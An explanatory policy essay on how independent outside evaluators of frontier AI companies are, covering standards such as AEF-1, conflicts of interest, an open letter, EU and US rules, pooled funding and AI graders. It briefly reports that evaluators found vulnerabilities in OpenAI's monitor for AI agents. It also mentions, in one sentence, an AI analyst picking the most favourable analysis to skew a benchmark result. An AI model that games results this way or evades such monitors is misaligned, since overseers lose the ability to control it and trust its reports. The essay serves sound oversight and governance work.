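Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to ensure that the access companies have promised produces useful results. Access doesn't do this automatically. In METR's work at Anthropic, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Access is more likely to produce good evidence if evaluators can choose which records to sample, run their own tests and publish enough for others to check the result.

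Embedded evaluators also depend on what employees will tell them. Anthropic is encouraging its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. At OpenAI, contact with evaluators became the subject of a dispute in October. CNBC reports that the company dismissed three employees for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account and said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

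Outsiders can't easily judge between these accounts, and both could be partly true if messages to evaluators contained information the policy covered. Either way, employees who fear dismissal will probably tell evaluators less. Clear written rules on what staff may share, agreed before evaluators arrive, would reduce that fear and protect information the company has good reason to keep secret.

Bot Mutiny reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks inside OpenAI testing the system that monitors its AI agents, and found vulnerabilities in the version in use up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its live systems, but METR hasn't verified this.

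## Standards and laws on evaluator independence

METR negotiated separate terms with each company it worked in, and a smaller evaluator might have had to accept worse ones. A common standard would give every evaluator the same minimum terms to insist on, and readers could check reports against it. Developers have published their own advice, such as OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). The developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), describes how its members use outside assessments "where appropriate", which largely leaves the decision to each company. Evaluators have written stricter terms for themselves, and regulators have begun to define what they will accept as independent.

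### AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard

The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of twelve research organisations, which Transluce founded and chairs. It published its standard, AEF-1, on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluation, and evaluators answer a checklist about how far they met them. SecureBio, which helped to write the standard, explains how it applies the conditions to its own tests of biological risk:

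- Access: SecureBio asks for a version of the model close to the one the public will use, and for another without safety filters. If its access was too limited, it states this in its public report.
- Money and control: it asks some companies to cover its costs and takes nothing from others, and it discloses which. It never accepts payment that depends on the results, and no developer may control its work.
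- Analysis: it chooses the methods and controls the interpretation and wording of its public reports.
- Disclosure: it lists the tests, tools and settings, the versions of the model it used, and how long it had them.
- Redaction: a developer can ask it to remove confidential business information but can't remove a result for being unfavourable. SecureBio also states whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions.

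This is much more than readers learned from most of the reports that Staufer and colleagues scored.

Two of SecureBio's assignments show the limits of these conditions. It had four days with GPT-6 Astra, far short of AEF-1's guideline of 20. SecureBio's rule is to go ahead and disclose the shortage, which warns readers but doesn't produce the missing evidence. For its work with Anthropic, SecureBio needs the company's permission to publish. SecureBio's principles give it control over the public reports it writes, but they don't guarantee a public report on every assessment. A rule against redacting bad results has little force if the developer can block the whole report.

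SecureBio evidently reads AEF-1 as allowing an evaluator to take the developer's money if the payment doesn't depend on the findings. METR takes no payment from developers. Both organisations follow AEF-1, so a reader still has to look up whether the developer paid for an evaluation.

### Past employers and job offers

In December 2026 the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman looked for conflicts of interest that an evaluator could have while still complying with AEF-1 (Bak-Coleman 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*). The first example is the checklist's question about employment, which covers only evaluation staff who "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month, has just finished consulting for it or is considering a job offer from it can truthfully answer no.

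Medical and scientific journals usually look further back. The journal PNAS, for example, treats an author's competing interests as relevant if they fall within the 48 months before submission. Bak-Coleman gives three cases in which a question like that would have produced a different answer:

- One member of METR's team was in talks with Anthropic about a job during the assessment of Anthropic, and the checklist still recorded "No".
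- A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI on persuasion risks, and whom OpenAI lists as a contributor to GPT-4o's system card, later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.
- An economist left OpenAI for METR and is credited in METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. His recent job doesn't appear in that report's checklist.

The METR case is weaker than it first looks because, although the checklist failed, METR disclosed the job talks in the same report. In the other two cases, Bak-Coleman shows that a tie existed and that the standard didn't cover it. He doesn't show that the tie changed a finding. That is usually impossible to show for a conflict of interest, which is why journals ask authors about the tie rather than about its effect.

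AEF-1 also contains a general duty to disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. An evaluator who takes this seriously would report a recent job at the company. But evaluators decide for themselves what is relevant, and one with a conflict may sincerely believe that an old job makes no difference. A specific question about past jobs would remove the need for that judgement.

The best argument for a narrow question is that few people have the necessary skills, and many of those who do have worked at an AI company. That is a good reason not to exclude them, but they should still be asked about their past jobs. Suppose four of an evaluator's ten qualified staff worked for the developer in the past four years. Excluding them would leave six people to do the work. If they disclose their past jobs instead, all ten can take part, and the other six can review their work. A 48-month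 question would therefore place almost no burden on the evaluator.

Some evaluators already go further than disclosure for certain ties. If Apollo Research considers someone to have a financial interest in the organisation under evaluation, it removes them from that evaluation. This seems right for shares, since shareholders profit directly from a good result. The rule would also exclude former employees who still hold equity, who are a larger concern than former employees in general.

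### Rivals and relatives

AEF-1 doesn't allow a developer to have organisational or financial control of the evaluator testing its system. Bak-Coleman points out that this condition doesn't cover the developer's rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic could each control an evaluator that assesses the other without breaking it. The evaluator would only have to disclose a competitor's equity stake.

Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, a company that OpenAI announced in November 2026 as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. He notes that the public announcements don't establish whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The gap could therefore matter in practice, but this case is not evidence that anyone has exploited it.

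Most rules guard against bias in favour of the developer being evaluated, but a rival's stake in the evaluator creates a bias against that developer. If Anthropic controlled an evaluator, for example, readers would have reason to doubt a harsh report on OpenAI but would find a favourable one unusually convincing.

The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology treat a guideline panel member's tie to a company as relevant if the company makes a product that competes with one under discussion. The member may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations. An AI evaluation organisation could easily adopt a similar rule, letting staff with ties to a rival of the developer being evaluated build and run tests while colleagues without such ties decide what the report concludes. This works less well if the rival has a stake in the whole organisation, because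 there may then be no colleagues without ties.

Bak-Coleman also invents a case in which no specific question in the checklist would reveal any of the evaluator's conflicts of interest. The evaluator gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, who still works there. Their father's charity funds his evaluation group, and the siblings had asked their father to invest in the company. Halfway through the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a job at four times his salary. He writes a favourable report and accepts the job.

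The story is deliberately absurd, and the general duty to disclose would cover most of it. More specific questions wouldn't stop a dishonest evaluator from lying, but they would make the lie explicit and help honest evaluators who hadn't thought of a relative's shares as their own conflict.

### The next invitation

The brother in Bak-Coleman's story also worries that the company won't invite him back if he criticises it. Disclosing this conflict of interest does little to resolve it, because every evaluator that depends on developers for access has the same conflict, and no unconnected colleague can take over. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR acknowledged this conflict.

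A contract for several years would ease this pressure, since the developer couldn't drop the evaluator after one unfavourable report. The pressure would return as the contract neared its end, unless a regulator or another third party chose the next evaluator.

### Donors with stakes in AI companies

Donations fund much of the evaluation work that developers don't pay for. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traced this money and described a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that has put large sums into reducing catastrophic risks from AI. Bak-Coleman argues that placing a non-profit between the investor and the evaluator doesn't remove the investor's influence.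 In a later post, he criticises AEF-1 for allowing donors' stakes to go undisclosed.

Bak-Coleman tests the evaluators against a standard that METR wrote for itself. METR asks its staff to write down each potential conflict of interest in full, then consider whether a reasonable outsider who read it would trust the assessment materially less. He asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell, and oil investors' charities funded their inspectors.

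The comparison is effective as a point about public trust but less convincing as evidence of bias in a particular direction. Someone who holds shares in an AI company gains if its models look safe. But many of these donors give because they fear that AI could be catastrophic, and an evaluator who wants to please them might exaggerate the danger. Both pressures may act on the same evaluator, and they may not cancel out. The tobacco case that Bak-Coleman links to also involved a more direct tie than a donor who owns shares, because Philip Morris itself funded the foundation.

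He expects the reply that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold their shares. He answers that the structure matters more than anyone's intentions, and that the public has to find the arrangement legitimate. After his first post, people involved in the Forum pointed him to AEF-1, which led him to write the second.

Evaluators could address undisclosed stakes fairly simply by asking each large donor to declare holdings in AI companies above some threshold, and publishing the answers. They couldn't verify every declaration, but readers would at least know whether the donor stood to gain from the result. Refusing all money from donors with such holdings would be much harder, because the obvious replacement is money from the developers.

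### The Forum's letter on embedded evaluators

AEF-1 came out before the leading companies promised to let evaluators work inside them. On 18 September 2026 the Forum published an open letter on the new arrangements, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people had signed it at publication, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and Transluce later put the number above 200. The signatories set five conditions:

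1. Evaluators should be independent, keep full editorial control, and disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest.
2. Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should be able to publish their findings and evidence and speak directly to the company's board.
4. Companies shouldn't retaliate for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators need funding that would survive such conclusions.
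5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

The letter is stricter than AEF-1 on ownership. Under the letter, no frontier AI company, whether the host or a rival, should own or govern an embedded evaluator. A minority investment like Anthropic's in Goodfire may still be acceptable, since an investor with a small stake neither owns nor governs the company.

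The letter also rules out "other significant commercial business" between evaluators and AI companies. On a plain reading, Accenture's evaluation of Anthropic's models fails this condition, unless Accenture does very little work promoting Anthropic's tools. The letter has no legal force, so nobody can use it to make either company change the arrangement.

The redaction rule would be harder to apply. Companies could remove material only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety, and only through a time-limited process. Anthropic could plausibly say it redacted METR's assessment to protect intellectual property and public safety. Infobae reports that METR conceded that its report doesn't make the evidence transparent and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. The letter's list of permitted reasons might not have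 changed that outcome. It would help more if someone other than the company decided whether each redaction fitted the list.

The protection from retaliation covers evaluators but not the employees who talk to them. Employees need it too if they are to have the candid one-to-one conversations the letter calls for. Protection for employees was the issue in the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals in October.

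### Public rules in the EU and the United States

The letter's signatories want governments or standards bodies to codify and enforce conditions like these. The EU has partly done this, while the White House has relied on a voluntary agreement.

| Rule | Force | Subject of the evaluation | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Law, with a code that spells out the duties | General-purpose models with systemic risk | Qualified external evaluators, independent of the provider |
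| Draft EU rules on access, April 2026 | Draft | General-purpose models | The European Commission itself |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary | Safety practices of the six companies that signed | "An independent external auditor or evaluator" |

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models that could cause harm on a large scale, to assess and reduce that risk. The accompanying code of practice specifies when they need outside evaluators. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, checks whether companies comply, so it has to decide which evaluators are good enough. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026 and published a report on the discussion in October. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes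 a system that would score evaluators on their qualifications and their independence, meaning freedom from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. The AI Office presents this as its current view, which may change.

A score can record degrees of independence that a yes-or-no question can't, such as the difference between an evaluator that earns 5 per cent of its income from one developer and one that earns 60 per cent. But if the independence score is added to others and only the total counts, a high score for qualifications can offset close ties to the developer. Suppose evaluator X gets 9 out of 10 for qualifications and 3 for independence, while evaluator Y gets 6 for each. Both total 12, and the developer would probably prefer X. A separate minimum of, say, 5 on each scale would exclude X and keep Y.

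The rule's effect will also depend on whether ordinary fees from the provider count as financial influence. If they do, few evaluators will qualify unless somebody else pays them. If they don't, the rule will exclude owners and business partners but still allow the most common financial tie.

Regulators can also run tests themselves. The AI Act gives the Commission access to models through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Draft rules would specify that these means include the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), the infrastructure it runs on, and every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, supports this because testing through an interface alone can miss some systemic risks. With this access, the Commission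 would depend less on the developer's goodwill than any evaluator who needs an invitation. It would also help with technical independence, because the Commission could keep a fixed copy of the model and repeat a test on it later. The Commission would still need staff who could use the access well.

The White House accord is much looser. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it in September 2026. NPR reports that they pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with an outside auditor or evaluator on their safety practices. The word "independent" in the pledge could describe a non-profit funded by donations or an accounting firm that sells the company's software. The accord is voluntary, so a company that interprets the word broadly risks only its reputation.

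Evaluation methods are also a weak point, so an auditor with no ties to the company can still report a meaningless result. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that researchers haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively, and that results get less accurate as systems become more complex.

### Who pays, and who chooses

Evaluators now get their money mainly from the developers they assess or from donors, and each source has the problems described above. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that the leading companies pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the evaluators. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society.

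Each company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million a year for annual spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. Koivula and Tlaie compare this with the average audit fees of large American companies. It would be generous by the standards of AI evaluation. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of free credits, so the smallest of these contributions would cover the credits for more than 20 such investigations.

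The case for the fund draws on financial auditing, where companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. Koivula and Tlaie write that empirical research shows a systematic bias in audits towards findings that suit management. Their main example is Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in the early 2000s. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and overlooked signs of fraud.

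Enron's collapse is a single case, so it can't show how common such bias is. It is also better evidence for the Forum's ban on other significant business than for pooled fees, because Andersen sold Enron consulting separately from the audit. An AI assessment fund would need both rules, since even if a fund had paid for Enron's audit, Andersen would still have had a valuable consulting client to lose.

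Another argument for letting the fund choose the evaluator holds even if everyone is honest. Suppose two evaluators are equally competent, but one has a stricter idea of a serious fault. The strict one would report serious faults in 40 per cent of models and the lenient one in 20 per cent. If every developer hires the lenient evaluator, published reports will show serious faults in 20 per cent of models. If the fund assigns the two at random, the figure will be about 30 per cent, even though neither evaluator has changed its findings. An AI analyst that picks the most favourable of several defensible analyses skews a benchmark result in the same way as developers who all hire the lenient evaluator.

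Random assignment would also let the fund measure how strict each evaluator is, because over time each would see a similar mix of models. This would take many evaluations: the 20-point difference would have a margin of error of about 12 points with 100 models each, but roughly 40 with ten. Because so few leading models come out each year, the fund would do better to occasionally give the same model to two evaluators and compare their reports.

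Koivula and Tlaie would also rotate evaluators after a set period, as the UK requires for auditors of listed companies. Rotation limits an evaluator's attachment to one client, but it also loses knowledge. METR's investigators at OpenAI were still correcting a misreading of the agents' messages on their third visit, and a new team would repeat mistakes like that unless the old one left good notes and stayed available for questions.

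Evaluators paid from a common fund would still face some pressure, because the money would come from the industry and companies could cut voluntary contributions if they disliked the findings. A levy set by law would prevent such cuts. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum could start the fund and that philanthropists could add to it, so the fund would also need rules on donors' stakes. Developers would still control access to their systems. The fund could make access a condition of membership, but a company that left would face no penalty unless a law or an insurer required the assessment. Koivula and Tlaie hope that insurers will eventually offer lower premiums to companies that undergo credible assessments.

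### AI tools in the rules

These rules all concern people and money. An evaluator could fully satisfy the Forum's letter while using one of the developer's own models to read the records, mark the answers and draft the findings. The letter calls for openness about methods, and a conscientious evaluator would take that to include disclosing the use of AI. Its fifth condition gives evaluators the same tools as the company's own risk staff, which at an AI company presumably include the company's models. That improves access but makes technical dependence more likely. Embedding several organisations gives less protection than it seems to if they all use those tools.

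SecureBio's list of disclosures under AEF-1 includes "frameworks, agent scaffolds, tools, and other settings". "Tools" could cover an AI grader, but the list doesn't mention graders or require evaluators to disclose which company made one or to check its marks against human marks. Another of SecureBio's rules incidentally limits the choice of grader. SecureBio shares its holdout set with nobody, and it doesn't give companies the solutions or scoring information for its other private tests. Sending an answer key to a grader on the developer's own service might break that rule.

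In the EU, the phrase "operational influence" might cover some technical dependence, because a provider that can update or withdraw the model that grades an evaluator's tests has some influence over the evaluator's operations. The AI Office could clarify this by adding a sentence to its scoring system. Otherwise, an evaluator could get full marks for independence while relying on the provider's model for every verdict.

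Guidance on reporting evaluations comes closer to addressing the problem than conflict-of-interest rules do. The International Network's advice on automated testing already covers logs of an AI grader's work. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada is drafting principles for what evaluators, from developers to government agencies, should disclose. Its *What information should AI evaluators share?* describes its proposals as consistent with the Network's advice and with NIST's. But if evaluators treat disclosure about AI grading as separate from independence, a reader who looks only at the conflict-of-interest section won't learn that the developer's model did the grading.

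AEF-1 could fix this by adding a checklist question on whether a model made by the developer, or by a competitor, wrote, ran, graded or analysed any part of the evaluation. If so, the evaluator would name the model and the steps it performed. This needn't be a burden. Bak-Coleman discloses in a short footnote that he used AI extensively to build his chart of the evaluators' ties, and asks readers to report errors.

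A ban on graders from the target model's family would be simple to check but less useful than it appears, because graders from different companies also share many errors. An evaluator working with confidential records may also have access only to the developer's models. Requiring people to grade a random sample would catch errors from any source and show readers how large they were. It seems reasonable to require this whenever an AI grader's judgement affects the main finding, and to restrict graders from the target's family only where nobody can do the human check.

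The rule would also have to specify who supplies the reference labels used to correct the grader's errors. In an embedded evaluation, most of the people who already have permission to read the transcripts are the developer's employees. If they supplied the labels, the correction would rely on the judgement of the company being evaluated. The evaluator's own staff would have to label the transcripts, and the contract would have to give them time to do it.
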